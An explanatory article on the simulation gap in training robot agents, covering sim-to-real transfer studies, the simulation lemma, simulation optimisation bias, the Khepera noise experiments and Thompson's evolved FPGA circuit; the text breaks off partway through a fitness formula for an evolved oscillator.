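# The simulation gap in training AI agents

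## What the simulation gap is and where it comes from

The simulation gap, also called the reality gap or sim-to-real gap, is the difference between a simulated environment and the real one it represents. Developers train and test many AI agents, especially robots, in simulators before using them elsewhere, and an agent that scores well in the simulator can fail outside it. Roboticists have worked on this problem since the early 1990s, and developers of self-driving cars and software agents now face versions of it.

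In *HANDFUL*, for example, Foong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm with a four-fingered hand to pick up a block about seven centimetres wide. The robot chose its movements using a policy, a rule that determines its next movement from what it observes. Here the policy was a neural network. The team trained it by reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries actions and a training program adjusts the policy towards whatever earns a higher score, or reward. The researchers wrote a reward formula that gave points for bringing the palm and the chosen fingers close to the block and, with by far the largest weight, for lifting the block towards a target. It deducted points for fast arm movements and for pressing on the table. The training took place in a simulator, a program that computes how the arm, hand and block would move. The team trained nine policies, which differed in the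 fingers they used and the pose they started from, and each succeeded more than 91% of the time in simulation.

The team then tested each policy on the physical arm, with ten attempts on each of two blocks. Researchers call this step transfer, or zero-shot transfer if the policy gets no further training in the real world. Success rates fell to between 10% and 75%. The policy with the best simulated score, 99.3%, succeeded twice in twenty attempts. Foong and colleagues point out a weakness in the comparison, which is that the physical arm replayed motions recorded in simulation and so could not correct itself when the block shifted. That must account for some of the drop, and perhaps for some of the spread between policies, since a grasp that needs constant small adjustments would suffer most.

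Researchers train agents in simulators mostly because reinforcement learning needs a huge number of attempts. Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026), in *Into My Arms*, wanted a humanoid robot to lift a person out of bed and into a wheelchair. They ran 2,048 copies of the scene at once on a single graphics card and had a competitive policy in about an hour. Simulation is also safer, because dangerous failures don't hurt anyone. For comparison, the team trained some policies without the extra guidance it had designed, and one of these carried the simulated patient upside down by the ankles, while two others threw the patient into the air. *Simulation-Driven Imitation Learning for Biosignals-Free Shared-Autonomy Prosthetic Grasping* (2026) describes large-scale data collection on real robotic hands as expensive, slow and liable to damage the hardware. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025),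 in their survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, cite repeatability as another advantage. A simulator can test two algorithms in exactly the same scene, which no physical laboratory can quite do.

Doubts about training robots in simulation are nearly as old as the practice. Around 1990 some researchers wanted to breed robot controllers by artificial evolution, keeping and varying the better performers of each generation. Testing every candidate on a physical robot would have taken far too long, so they expected to work largely in simulation. In *Artificial Life and Real Robots*, a paper for a conference in Paris in December 1991, Rodney Brooks examined the difficulty of moving such programs onto real robots. He thought it "a near certainty" that programs which worked well on simulated robots would completely fail on real ones, because real sensing and actuation differ from their simulated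 versions and a robot's true dynamics are very hard to simulate. This prediction was too strong. Within four years several groups had evolved controllers in simulation for real robots, and policies trained in simulation have since beaten human champions at drone racing. But the problems Brooks identified are still recognized, and sensing, actuation and dynamics are three of the four headings under which Aljalbout and colleagues sort the causes of the gap today.

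### Two gaps, one of which depends on the policy

People often use a single phrase for two different quantities. Aljalbout and colleagues separate them. Call the simulated environment $M_s$ and the real one $M_r$. Each has a transition model $T$, which gives the probability of every possible next state of the robot and its surroundings, given the present state $s$ and the robot's action $a$. Each also has an observation model $O$, which gives the probability of every possible sensor reading in state $s$. The simulation gap consists mainly of a difference in each:

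$$G_{\text{dyn}}(M_s, M_r) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim M_r}\left[ D\left( T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a) \,\|\, T_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a) \right) \right]$$

$$G_{\text{perc}}(M_s, M_r) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim S_r}\left[ D\left( O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, O_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s) \right) \right]$$

$D$ is any measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The dot stands for all possible next states in the first formula and all possible readings in the second. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over state-action pairs from the real environment in the first formula and over real states, $S_r$, in the second. So $G_{\text{dyn}}$ is the average error in the simulator's predictions of the next state, and $G_{\text{perc}}$ is the average error in its predictions of sensor readings.

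The performance gap is a difference in one policy's score:

$$G_{\text{perf}}(M_s, M_r, \pi) = \left| J_{M_s}(\pi) - J_{M_r}(\pi) \right|, \qquad J_M(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t) \right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $J_M(\pi)$ is its average total reward in environment $M$. $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward at step $t$ for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $H$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The vertical bars denote the absolute value. Experimenters commonly use the success rate instead of $J$. On that measure, the performance gap of the worst block-lifting policy was 99.3 minus 10, or about 89 points, and the smallest gap among the nine was about 19.

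The policy $\pi$ appears only in the formula for the performance gap. One simulator paired with one robot therefore has a separate performance gap for each policy, but roughly one simulation gap. The simulation gap is only roughly fixed because the states it is averaged over depend on which policy is acting. A simulator can have a large simulation gap while a particular policy has a small performance gap. For example, wrong wall colours in the simulator don't affect a policy that reads only joint angles, and an arm that moves slowly and keeps checking its position will still reach its target if the simulated motor delay is wrong. Developers can also aim for this tolerance, for instance by training one policy across many simulators with randomly drawn parameters, which is called domain randomisation.

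*SimRetract* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with policies that ran live on the robot, which avoids the problem with replayed motions. The robot arm takes over a retractor, the tool that holds a surgical wound open, from a surgeon's hand. The researchers trained eight variants of a policy on simulated demonstrations and tested each on 50 placements of the tool in simulation and 50 on a real dummy abdomen. Grasp rates ranged from 80% to 96% in simulation and from 22% to 90% on the real robot. The full version's grasp rate was 4 percentage points lower on the real robot than in simulation. The largest drop was 66 points, for the variant that saw the whole camera image, while the others saw only the part showing the instrument.

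The 66-point figure is open to the objection that blacking out the background changes the simulation gap itself, because it removes the pixels that the simulator draws badly from the policy's input. But six of the eight variants received the same kinds of input on the robot and differed only in their training, and their gaps still ranged from 2 to 32 points. The variant with the 32-point gap had learned from demonstrations with abrupt changes of direction instead of smooth curves. This lowered its score relative to the full version by 8 points in simulation and 36 points on the real arm.

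Aljalbout and colleagues conclude that the performance gap is the one to reduce in practice, since nobody can replicate reality exactly and successful transfer does not require it. They even write the goal of transfer as finding the policy with the smallest $G_{\text{perf}}$. But a small performance gap is useful only alongside a good real score, because a robot that never moves and fails in both environments has a gap of zero. The retractor trials include a milder case. The variant with the smallest gap, 2 points, had not been trained to recover from a disturbed approach. It grasped the tool in 78% of real trials but kept the wound open as the surgeon had set it in only 34%, compared with 78% for the full version.

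### Where the differences come from

The most familiar source of the gap is dynamics, the way things move and touch. Simulators usually treat bodies as perfectly rigid and reduce contact to a few points with a simple friction rule, because fuller models take too long to compute. Real materials give under pressure, friction changes with sliding speed, and a fingertip can stick, slip and let go within one grasp. Foong and colleagues ran trials with a red block and a black block of about the same size, but the black one had a slightly soft surface with higher friction. One policy succeeded in five of ten attempts with the black block and in none with the red one.

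A simulator can also have the right equations but the wrong values in them. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), a set of manipulation tests run both in simulation and on a real arm, a policy called GR00T N1.7 put an object into a bin in all nine simulated episodes but only three of nine real ones. The main cause was that the real plastic bin weighed far less than the simulated one, so it was easier to push out of place. Other effects are rarely simulated at all, such as the way a battery's voltage drops under load, which weakens the motors when they are working hardest.

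Sensing is another source of the gap. A depth camera measures the distance to the surface at each pixel. Its errors vary with range and surface material, and readings go missing in patches along the edges of objects. Many simulators add the same random noise everywhere instead. *DiffuDepGrasp* (2025) compared grasping policies trained on different kinds of simulated depth images. A policy trained on perfect images and one trained on images with random noise both did reasonably well in simulation, but on the real robot both scored 0% on objects they had trained with. A policy trained on images with a realistic imitation of the camera's own noise scored 97.5%. Random noise presumably didn't help because it doesn't prepare a policy for readings that go missing along edges.

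Part of the gap comes from actuation, the step that turns the policy's command into the robot's movement. A simulated motor typically delivers the requested force at once, while a real one lags. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), which studies a dexterous robot hand, lists backlash (the play between gear teeth), nonlinear motor control and response delays among the discrepancies between simulation and hardware. The manufacturer's own control software can be harder to deal with than any of these, because outsiders often cannot inspect it. Miller and colleagues simulated each joint with a standard formula that computes torque as a term proportional to the position error minus a term proportional to speed. The physical humanoid ran a different controller, whose exact equation they did not know, and the mismatch grew as the joints moved faster. To compensate, they played the motions back at a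 third of the training speed, but the same motion still did not always end the same way.

Aljalbout and colleagues put the rest under system design, meaning everything engineers build around the robot but leave out of the simulator. Messages between computers arrive late or get lost, and a robot that loses contact for long enough may slow to a halt, which hardly any simulation includes. Safety stops have a similar effect. The humanoid in the wheelchair experiment shuts down when its point of balance on the floor leaves a 12-centimetre square. Miller and colleagues could copy that rule into the simulator, where they ended the attempt and deducted 1,000 points of reward whenever the robot broke it. The robot also halts when a joint exceeds its rated torque or strays too far from its commanded position. Those stops happened often while the robot lowered the mannequin into the chair, and the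 team found no direct way to avoid them.

Simulated people are another source of the gap, and the survey classifies them under dynamics. People are harder to model than a bin, whose mass can be measured, because they react to the robot and do so differently on different days. Simulators mostly replace them with simple agents that follow set patterns. In the wheelchair simulation, the patient is an assembly of spheres and cylinders with 15 joints. To imitate spasms, Miller and colleagues trained some policies with random shoves of 300 to 500 newtons to the patient's chest, and those policies held the patient more tightly. The shoves don't reproduce a frightened patient grabbing the robot's arm, and the physical trials could not test for this because they used a mannequin. The retractor policy had an easier human to deal with, a simulated hand that only held the tool and yielded a little on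 contact. This is close to what a surgeon does while waiting for an assistant to take over.

### Two ways to fail

In the first kind of failure, training finds a policy that works only in the simulator. Training raises the score by any means the simulator allows, including exploiting the simulator's errors. Miller and colleagues had fixed their simulated wheelchair in place, so some policies pushed hard against it to help settle the patient, which would have tipped a real wheelchair over. The team noticed this and enlarged the chair's invisible collision boundary to keep the robot clear of the chair.

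In the second kind, a solution exists in reality but not in the simulator, so training cannot find it. The wheelchair repair probably caused a small instance of this, because a robot that must keep clear of the chair can never learn to steady itself lightly against it, as a human carer might. Wang and colleagues made a similar trade on purpose when they gave their simulated gripper slippery pads. The pads made grasps fail in training if they relied on friction to make up for poor alignment, although some of those grasps might well have held on the real arm.

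One of the two failures is much easier to notice than the other. When a policy exploits a simulator's error, it does worse on a real machine, and the performance gap measures the loss. The gap can't detect a solution that the search in simulation missed, because $G_{\text{perf}}$ compares two scores of a policy that somebody already has. The clearest evidence that such solutions exist comes from searches that used no simulator. In one of them, a circuit evolved on physical hardware came to work as a radio receiver for signals from nearby equipment.

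## Why small simulator errors can become large failures

A simulator can predict each step almost correctly and still give a badly wrong estimate of a policy's performance, because a policy takes many steps and an early error affects every step after it. A mathematical result called the simulation lemma limits how large the total error can get. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace it to a 2002 paper by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh on how a learning agent should explore an unfamiliar environment. The lemma covers one fixed policy. Training is a harder case because it selects one policy from a great many by simulated score, and the selection adds its own error.

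### The simulation lemma

Suppose an agent earns a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. An agent that earned 1 at every step forever would collect a weighted total of $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100, so every policy's total is between 0 and 100. The value of a state $s$ is the weighted total a policy is expected to earn from $s$ onwards, written $V(s)$ in reality and $\hat{V}(s)$ in the simulator.

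Suppose the simulator has the right rewards but slightly wrong transition probabilities. For each state, the L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the real and simulated probabilities of every possible next state. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest L1 distance in any state. The L1 distance counts misplaced probability twice, once where it is missing and once where it is added, so with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the simulator misplaces at most 0.5% of the probability at each step.

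The proof starts from the fact that a state's value equals the reward there plus $\gamma$ times the average value of the next state. Let $P(s' \mid s)$ be the probability that the policy takes the agent from $s$ to $s'$ in reality, and $\hat{P}(s' \mid s)$ the same probability in the simulator. Subtracting the simulated value from the real one cancels the reward and leaves two sums:

$$V(s) - \hat{V}(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} \left[ P(s' \mid s) - \hat{P}(s' \mid s) \right] \hat{V}(s') + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s) \left[ V(s') - \hat{V}(s') \right]$$

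The first sum is the new error from this step. At worst, the simulator moves a probability of $\varepsilon/2$ between a state worth nothing and a state worth the maximum, $1/(1-\gamma)$. The new error is therefore at most $\gamma\varepsilon / (2(1-\gamma))$, which in the example is about half a point. The second sum is the error that the agent still has ahead of it. If $\Delta$ is the largest error in any state, the second sum is at most $\gamma\Delta$. Together these give $\Delta \le \gamma\varepsilon / (2(1-\gamma)) + \gamma\Delta$, and solving for $\Delta$ gives the lemma:

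$$\Delta \le \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the limit is 49.5 points out of a possible 100, about a hundred times the half-point error from a single step.

The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly the number of steps that matter to the score. It appears twice in the formula because every step could be wrong, and one wrong step can lose the agent all its later reward. Doubling the horizon therefore roughly quadruples the limit. Errors in the reward are much less serious, as *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out. If the simulator's transitions were perfect but every reward was off by 0.01, the total could be off by at most 1 point.

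The figure of 49.5 is a worst case, and a pessimistic one. Lobel and Parr show that the usual proof overcounts. It lets the simulator misplace a fresh 0.5% of the total probability at every step, although some of that probability has already gone astray and cannot go astray again. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ the formula gives 247.5 points on a scale that ends at 100. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the real and simulated distributions still have in common. At least $1-\varepsilon/2$ of the overlap survives each step, so in the original example at least 61% of it remains after 100 steps. When the rewards are right, their limit is

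$$\Delta \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon/2)}$$

which comes to 33.1 points for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 71.2 for $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

Nobody can lower this limit without extra assumptions, because Lobel and Parr found a pair of tiny environments that reaches it exactly. In one, the agent earns 1 at every step forever. In the other, it has a 0.5% chance at each step of getting permanently stuck in a state where it earns nothing. For example, a robot carrying a tray might drop it once in 200 steps on average. If the simulator leaves out the drops, it gives the robot a score of 100, while the real score is 66.9. The worst case is therefore an error that recurs at every step, always lowers the robot's real score, and leaves the robot unable to recover.

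The L1 distance treats a miss of a millimetre and a miss of a metre alike, which is a drawback for robotics. A simulator that always places a gripper one millimetre from its true position has an L1 distance of 2, the largest possible, and the lemma then gives no useful limit. Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead use the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart the two outcomes are. They study how much more an agent loses through poor actions after deployment than in training, and derive a limit on the part that comes from the change of environment. This limit multiplies errors in the transitions by the square of the number of steps, and errors in the starting position by the number of steps.

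This approach relies on an assumption about how sharply the value can change between neighbouring states. In contact tasks the value can change very sharply, since a peg one millimetre to the side of its hole doesn't go in, and the limit then becomes too large to be useful. Qian and colleagues tested their theory on two small grid worlds, which have no contact physics.

The lemma also extends from a fixed policy to one optimised in the simulator. The simulator may score the policy that is best in reality up to 33.1 points too low and the optimised one up to 33.1 points too high, so the optimised policy can score up to 66.2 points below the best one in reality. This covers both kinds of failure from the previous section, the policy that works only in the simulator and the real solution that training misses. But 66.2 points is only an upper limit, and it doesn't show which way the errors usually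 go.

### Why the winning policy looks better than it is

A simulator's errors raise some policies' scores and lower others'. If developers picked a policy without looking at its score, the errors would be as likely to hurt it as to help it. But training keeps whichever policy scores best, and that policy usually scores well partly because it is good and partly because it benefits from the errors.

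A simulator might test 1,000 policies that each succeed 50% of the time on the real robot. If its errors in estimating their success rates are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, about two thirds of the policies will appear to succeed between 45% and 55% of the time. But the highest of the 1,000 scores will be, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring policy will appear to succeed about 66% of the time, even though its real success rate is still 50%. This overestimate grows slowly with the number of policies tested. The best of ten would appear to succeed about 58% of the time, and the best of a million about 74%.

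Selecting policies in simulation can still be worthwhile. If the true success rates also vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the top scorer among 1,000 policies appears to succeed about 73% of the time but actually succeeds about 61% of the time. It is still 11 points better than an average policy, even though the simulation overstates its success rate by about 11 points.

The example simplifies real training in two ways, with opposite effects. Similar policies benefit from the same errors, so 1,000 of them amount to fewer than 1,000 independent draws. Reinforcement learning also keeps adjusting one policy in whatever direction raises the score, rather than sampling policies at random, so the whole policy can come to depend on an error that helped only a little at first.

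Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the overestimate the simulation optimisation bias. They define it for training in several simulators at once. Draw $n$ simulators at random, each with its own values for such things as mass, friction and delay. Let $\hat{J}_n(\theta)$ be the average score, across those $n$ simulators, of the policy whose network has parameters $\theta$. Let $J(\theta)$ be its average across every simulator that the draw could have produced. The bias is

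$$b = \mathbb{E}\left[ \max_{\theta} \hat{J}_n(\theta) \right] - \max_{\theta} J(\theta) \ge 0$$

The first term is the winner's score, averaged over many draws. The second is the score of the policy that is best across all possible simulators. The bias is never negative, because the winner of each draw scores at least as high as that policy does in the same draw. The bias shrinks as $n$ grows, because an error that helps a policy in one simulator is less likely to help it in all of them.

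This reasoning assumes that the real robot behaves like one more draw from the same range of simulators. Guarantees for domain randomisation depend on the same assumption. If every simulator in the range leaves out the slack between gear teeth, adding more of them does not fix that error.

Muratore and colleagues also ran policies on two laboratory machines, one that tilts a plate to bring a ball to the plate's centre and one that drives a cart along a rail to keep a pole upright. They trained some policies in a single simulator set to the manufacturer's values and others in randomly varied simulators. The single-simulator policies solved both tasks in simulation. The team then tested each policy in 40 trials on the real plate and 10 on the real cart. The single-simulator policies failed in all but two of their trials with the ball and in every trial with the pole, while the policies from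 varied simulators succeeded in most cases.

The result fits the theory but doesn't isolate the optimisation bias. A policy trained with too short a motor delay, for example, could fail on the real machine even if it hadn't learned to exploit the error. Both tasks also leave little room for error. A fallen pole, much like the dropped tray, ends the attempt, so errors that could be corrected in a slower task are enough to cause failure.

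### A test with small robots

Twenty-four years earlier, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) came closer to separating the two effects with an experiment in *Noise and The Reality Gap*. They kept the robot, the tasks and the simulator's equations the same and changed only the amount of random noise in the simulation. If a search exploits the simulator's errors, both too little and too much noise should produce controllers that work worse on the real robot.

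The researchers used the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across with eight infrared sensors. Their simulator computed the robot's movement and sensor readings from equations whose constants they fitted to measurements on the real robot. A genetic algorithm then evolved small neural networks to control the simulated robot. Each run started from 64 random networks and made 1,000 evaluations, each consisting of two trials of 20 simulated seconds. A run took between 40 minutes and an hour on a workstation of the time.

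The first task was to cover as much ground as possible in a walled arena 50 centimetres square without hitting the walls or four cardboard cylinders. The second was to reach a desk lamp at the other end of a larger arena. For each task, the team made five runs without noise, five with as much noise as they had measured on the real robot, and five with twice that amount. They then loaded the controllers from all 30 runs onto the real Khepera and gave each two marks out of ten, one for the quality of its behaviour and one for how closely its real behaviour matched its simulated behaviour.

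| Simulated noise | Match, obstacle task | Match, light task | Quality, obstacle task | Quality, light task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 5.8 |

The measured noise level gave the closest match in both tasks. None of the ten controllers evolved with it scored below 6 for match, compared with four of the ten evolved without noise and two of the ten evolved with double noise. It also gave the highest quality scores, which Jakobi and colleagues attribute to coincidence. In their explanation, a controller evolved without noise can get by on strategies that succeed or fail depending on where the robot starts, while too much noise makes even a good controller's score depend on luck.

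These numbers are less reliable than they look. The experimenters scored their own robots by eye because they had found no objective measure, and each average covers only five controllers. Individual scores also overlap considerably. In each task, one controller that evolved without noise scored 8 for match, higher than several controllers from the middle group. Still, the same pattern appeared in two quite different tasks, and it matches the theory's prediction.

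The experiment also counts against more pessimistic readings of the lemma. Throughout the research, the real robot's behaviour always bore at least some resemblance to the simulated robot's, and the team judged one light-seeking controller to behave identically in both. But the Khepera was an easy case, because it has accurate motors and moves on a flat floor. Jakobi and colleagues thought it was probably far easier to simulate than many other robots, and they doubted that their method would stay practical for robots with more complicated sensing.

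### How controllers exploited the wrong noise

Two of the 30 controllers are clear examples of exploitation. One evolved for the obstacle task in a simulation without noise, where the robot always reacts the same way to the same situation. The controller could therefore turn exactly ninety degrees every time and circle the arena indefinitely at a high score. The real Khepera never turns by exactly the same angle twice, so its path drifted, and it ran into things because the network ignored the sensors on one side.

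The other controller was evolved for the light task with double noise. It used two sensors, one on each side, and each drove the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp squarely, both sensors caught too little light to register as an input to the network. In simulation, the exaggerated noise kept pushing both readings over the threshold at once, which drove the robot forwards. The real sensors were less noisy, so the real robot jittered from side to side, crept towards the lamp and sometimes backed into the rear wall. It scored 2 for match, the lowest mark in the experiment.

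The light-seeking case is the more surprising of the two because engineers often add noise to a simulator as a precaution, assuming that a controller that copes with more disturbance than it will ever meet must be safe. Jakobi and colleagues set out partly to test this idea and describe their support for it as inconclusive. Extra noise is another difference between the simulator and the world, and a search can produce a controller that depends on it.

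Stories like these are common in the field. They are good evidence that exploitation happens and of how it works, but poor evidence of how often it happens. Researchers write up the exploits that are easy to explain or amusing to watch, while a policy that relies slightly on a wrong friction value scores somewhat lower on the robot and nobody finds out why. Even here, where the number of controllers is known, Jakobi and colleagues present the two as examples and don't count how many others relied on a wrong noise level. Such cases don't support Muratore and colleagues' claim that any optimisation method will automatically exploit a simulator's imperfections. Their own inequality allows a bias of zero, and some of the Khepera controllers transferred with hardly any loss.

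### Keeping the search away from the errors

Jakobi built on this work by developing what he called minimal simulations. The designer first decides which features of the real world the behaviour needs, such as an infrared reading that rises as a wall gets closer. The simulator models those features, with some variation to allow for inaccuracy. It also has to contain other, arbitrary details, which the designer varies at random from one trial to the next. A controller that relied on one of these details would succeed in some trials and fail in others, so evolution would discard it.

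Such a simulator can be crude and therefore fast. Jakobi used the method on the Khepera, on a camera robot that hung from a gantry and on an eight-legged walking robot. He argued that any controller that stayed reliably fit in a properly built minimal simulation was guaranteed to work in reality. Building one properly is difficult because the designer has to know beforehand which features the behaviour needs. The method rules out exploits, but it equally rules out solutions that rely on real effects the designer left out or randomised.

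*Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) describes the transferability approach, which relies less on the designer's judgement but needs some trials on the real robot. The search tests a few controllers on the robot and measures how far each one's real behaviour departs from its simulated behaviour. From these results it learns a function that takes a description of any controller's behaviour and estimates how well the simulator can be trusted for it. This estimate becomes a second objective beside the simulated score. The search keeps the controllers that no other controller beats on both objectives, so it tends to move away from the parts of the simulator that have proved unreliable. In the group's experiments with a small wheeled robot and a four-legged one, about ten physical trials were enough to find controllers that worked well.

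The transferability approach directly counters the optimisation bias, since a policy that scores well only because of a simulator error now does poorly on the second objective. But the search will also tend to discard a controller that does much better on the real robot than in simulation, because that too is a large mismatch.

### Why many errors do little harm

Most simulators are wrong in hundreds of ways, and robots trained in them often work anyway. One reason is that the lemma's worst case assumes an agent that can't recover. If the robot with the tray had a 10% chance at each step of picking the tray up again after a drop, its real score would be about 95.7 instead of 66.9, and the simulator's overestimate would fall from 33 points to about 4. $\varepsilon$ would stay the same, because the simulator would still leave out the 0.5% chance of dropping the tray.

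Robots recover from small errors mainly through feedback, measuring the result of each action and correcting for it in the next. For example, suppose an arm is 10 centimetres from its target and its motors deliver 20% less movement than the simulator predicts. A single movement computed in advance would leave it 2 centimetres short. If the arm instead measures the remaining distance at every step and tries to move half of it, it covers 40% of the remainder each time, compared with 50% in simulation, and is within a millimetre of the target after ten steps.

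A small control program in the Khepera robot compared each wheel's actual speed with the requested one and adjusted the motor according to the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error was changing. Bumps in the floor and friction in the axle disturbed the speed from moment to moment, but over time each wheel travelled about the right distance. Jakobi and colleagues could therefore leave most details of those disturbances out of their simulator.

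Feedback doesn't protect a policy against every error, and it copes especially badly with delay. Suppose the same arm has perfect motors, but its measurements arrive one step late and the simulator leaves out this delay. In simulation, the best rule is to order the whole remaining distance at once, because the arm then reaches the target in one step. The real arm also reaches the target, but it then acts on an old measurement that still shows 10 centimetres to go, moves 10 centimetres too far, and swings back and forth forever. Ordering half the remaining distance at each step is slower in simulation, but it settles on the target in reality. Optimising in simulation can therefore select the policy least able to tolerate the error.

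A wrong simulator can also be good enough because only some of its errors count. In the proof of the lemma, the second sum contains the error at the next state, and the same equation applies there. Substituting it repeatedly turns the total error into a sum of one-step errors along the path that the policy takes in the real environment, as *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) sets out. Each error is weighted by the discount and by how likely the robot is to be in that state. A state that the policy never reaches has no weight, so a delivery robot that stays on flat floors loses nothing if its simulator gets staircases wrong.

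Developers don't know which situations the finished policy will encounter until they have trained it. They usually measure the real system while an earlier policy or a human controls it, so the simulator is most accurate for that kind of behaviour. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version of the lemma that covers this case. Its limit on the error has one term for the simulator's inaccuracy and another for how far the new policy departs from the one that gathered the data. Training tends to increase the second term because it favours behaviour that scores better than the old behaviour.

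A few more trials on the real machine can sometimes correct these failures. Jakobi and colleagues mention an earlier project in which Nolfi, Miglino and Parisi also evolved obstacle-avoiding controllers for a simulated Khepera, using a coarser simulator built from sampled sensor readings. The controllers did poorly on the real robot at first, but they worked after a few more generations of evolution on the robot itself.

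## Evolved circuits that used physics no simulator contained

The Khepera controllers came from searches that scored their candidates in a simulator. In the 1990s a few researchers used the same kind of search to evolve electronic circuits, but they built every candidate on a physical device and scored it by measuring what it did. This method is known as intrinsic hardware evolution. It can make use of any physical effect in the device or the room around it, including effects nobody has thought of, so these experiments are a good place to look for any useful solutions that simulators miss.

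### Thompson's tone discriminator

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the best-known case. Adrian Thompson, of the University of Sussex, used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuit can be changed by loading a new string of bits into its memory. He used 100 of the chip's 4,096 cells, all in one corner. Each cell could combine signals from its four neighbours with a simple logic function, such as AND, and could also pass signals straight across. A string of 1,800 bits specified all the functions and connections.

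The circuit had to distinguish two square waves, one repeating 1,000 times a second (1 kHz) and the other 10,000 times (10 kHz). Its output had to stay at 5 volts for one and 0 for the other. An engineer would normally time the wave against a clock, or against a capacitor charging through a resistor, but Thompson supplied neither. The cells alone seemed far too fast. A signal crosses a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while even the faster wave takes 0.1 milliseconds to repeat, more than 20,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

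The search started from 50 random strings. For each string, the computer configured the chip, played ten half-second bursts of tone in random order and measured the average output voltage during each burst. The score was the difference between the average voltages for the 1 kHz and 10 kHz bursts, with a small correction so that a circuit that copied its input to its output scored zero. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The other 49 came from recombining the better strings and flipping an average of 2.7 bits per string. Thompson ran 5,000 generations, or 250,000 tests of about five seconds each, which took two to three weeks.

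None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. By generation 220 the best one was mostly copying its input, and by generation 2,800 its only fault was a rapid flicker at 10 kHz. Thompson saw no errors after about generation 4,100. He writes that some of the voltages along the way would "seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". The transistors in logic gates amplify so strongly that their output normally jumps straight to 0 or 1. Designers preserve this behavior by following rules, such as letting a signal feed back to its source only in step with a clock. Thompson imposed no such rules, so the search could wire the gates into loops and use intermediate voltages.

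### The cells that seemed to do nothing

Retellings often say that the circuit used 37 cells. Their most repeated claim is that five of these had no connection to the rest, yet the circuit stopped working if anyone disabled even one of the five.

Thompson's own account is milder. He froze cells at constant values one at a time, leaving each one frozen if this didn't harm the circuit's performance. This left 32 working cells, including a few with no path of connections to the output. Freezing one of those in the top left corner had only a small effect, such as a stray pulse or a slight delay. Freezing one at the bottom right badly degraded the circuit. But that cell wasn't isolated, because two working connections passed through it to other cells, even though the result of its own logic function wasn't passed on.

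Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. He later examined the circuit more closely with Paul Layzell, an engineer also at Sussex, and they traced the effect to timing. The cells all lay on or beside the path of signals whose delays were critical, and interfering with the cells apparently changed those delays slightly.

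Thompson and Layzell found it harder to explain how the circuit measured time. Whenever the input went high, every loop settled into a fixed state within about 20 nanoseconds and stayed there until the input fell. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the fall, the output was correct for the length of the pulse. Something in the chip must have kept changing after all the activity they could detect had stopped. They guessed that a stray capacitance, an unintended ability of nearby pieces of metal and silicon to store charge, slowly gained or lost charge during the pulse. They simulated the circuit with many different delays and stray capacitances, but neither the simulated version nor a copy they built from separate chips ever did the task.

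This solution therefore worked on the chip, but the researchers could not build a simulator in which it worked, even when they had the finished circuit to study. It is less clear how much an engineer would lose by missing it, since the task is trivial with a clock and the evolved circuit's main advantage is its size. Thompson thinks a human designer would have needed significantly more silicon, though he concedes that such claims are "always open to attack from genius designers".

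### Ten transistors and a radio signal

Layzell also evolved circuits from individual transistors, which give a search even more freedom than logic cells. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes the equipment he built for this, the evolvable motherboard. It was a triangular grid of electronic switches with sockets for plug-in components, and a computer could connect any component to any other by opening and closing switches. The board had about 1,500 switches, according to *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (Bird, Layzell and colleagues, 2003). The switches were also semiconductor devices, and each behaved like a small resistor with a little capacitance and inductance, so it could become a working part of the circuit.

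Layzell plugged in ten transistors and tried to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit whose output voltage rises and falls at a fixed rate. Ordinary oscillators take their timing from a capacitor that discharges through a resistor, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so he wanted to do without them. In preliminary runs he rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation, but random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, because their voltages have to lie within narrow limits. He therefore gave credit for any output signal, even noise, to give the search something to build on.

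The score for each circuit was

$$
\text{fitness} =
\begin{cases}
a + k\,\dfrac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\left(f_{\text{target}} - \left|f_{\text{target}} - f\right|\right) & \text{if } f > 60\ \text{Hz} \\[2ex]
a & \text{if } f \le 60\ \text{Hz}
\end{cases}
$$

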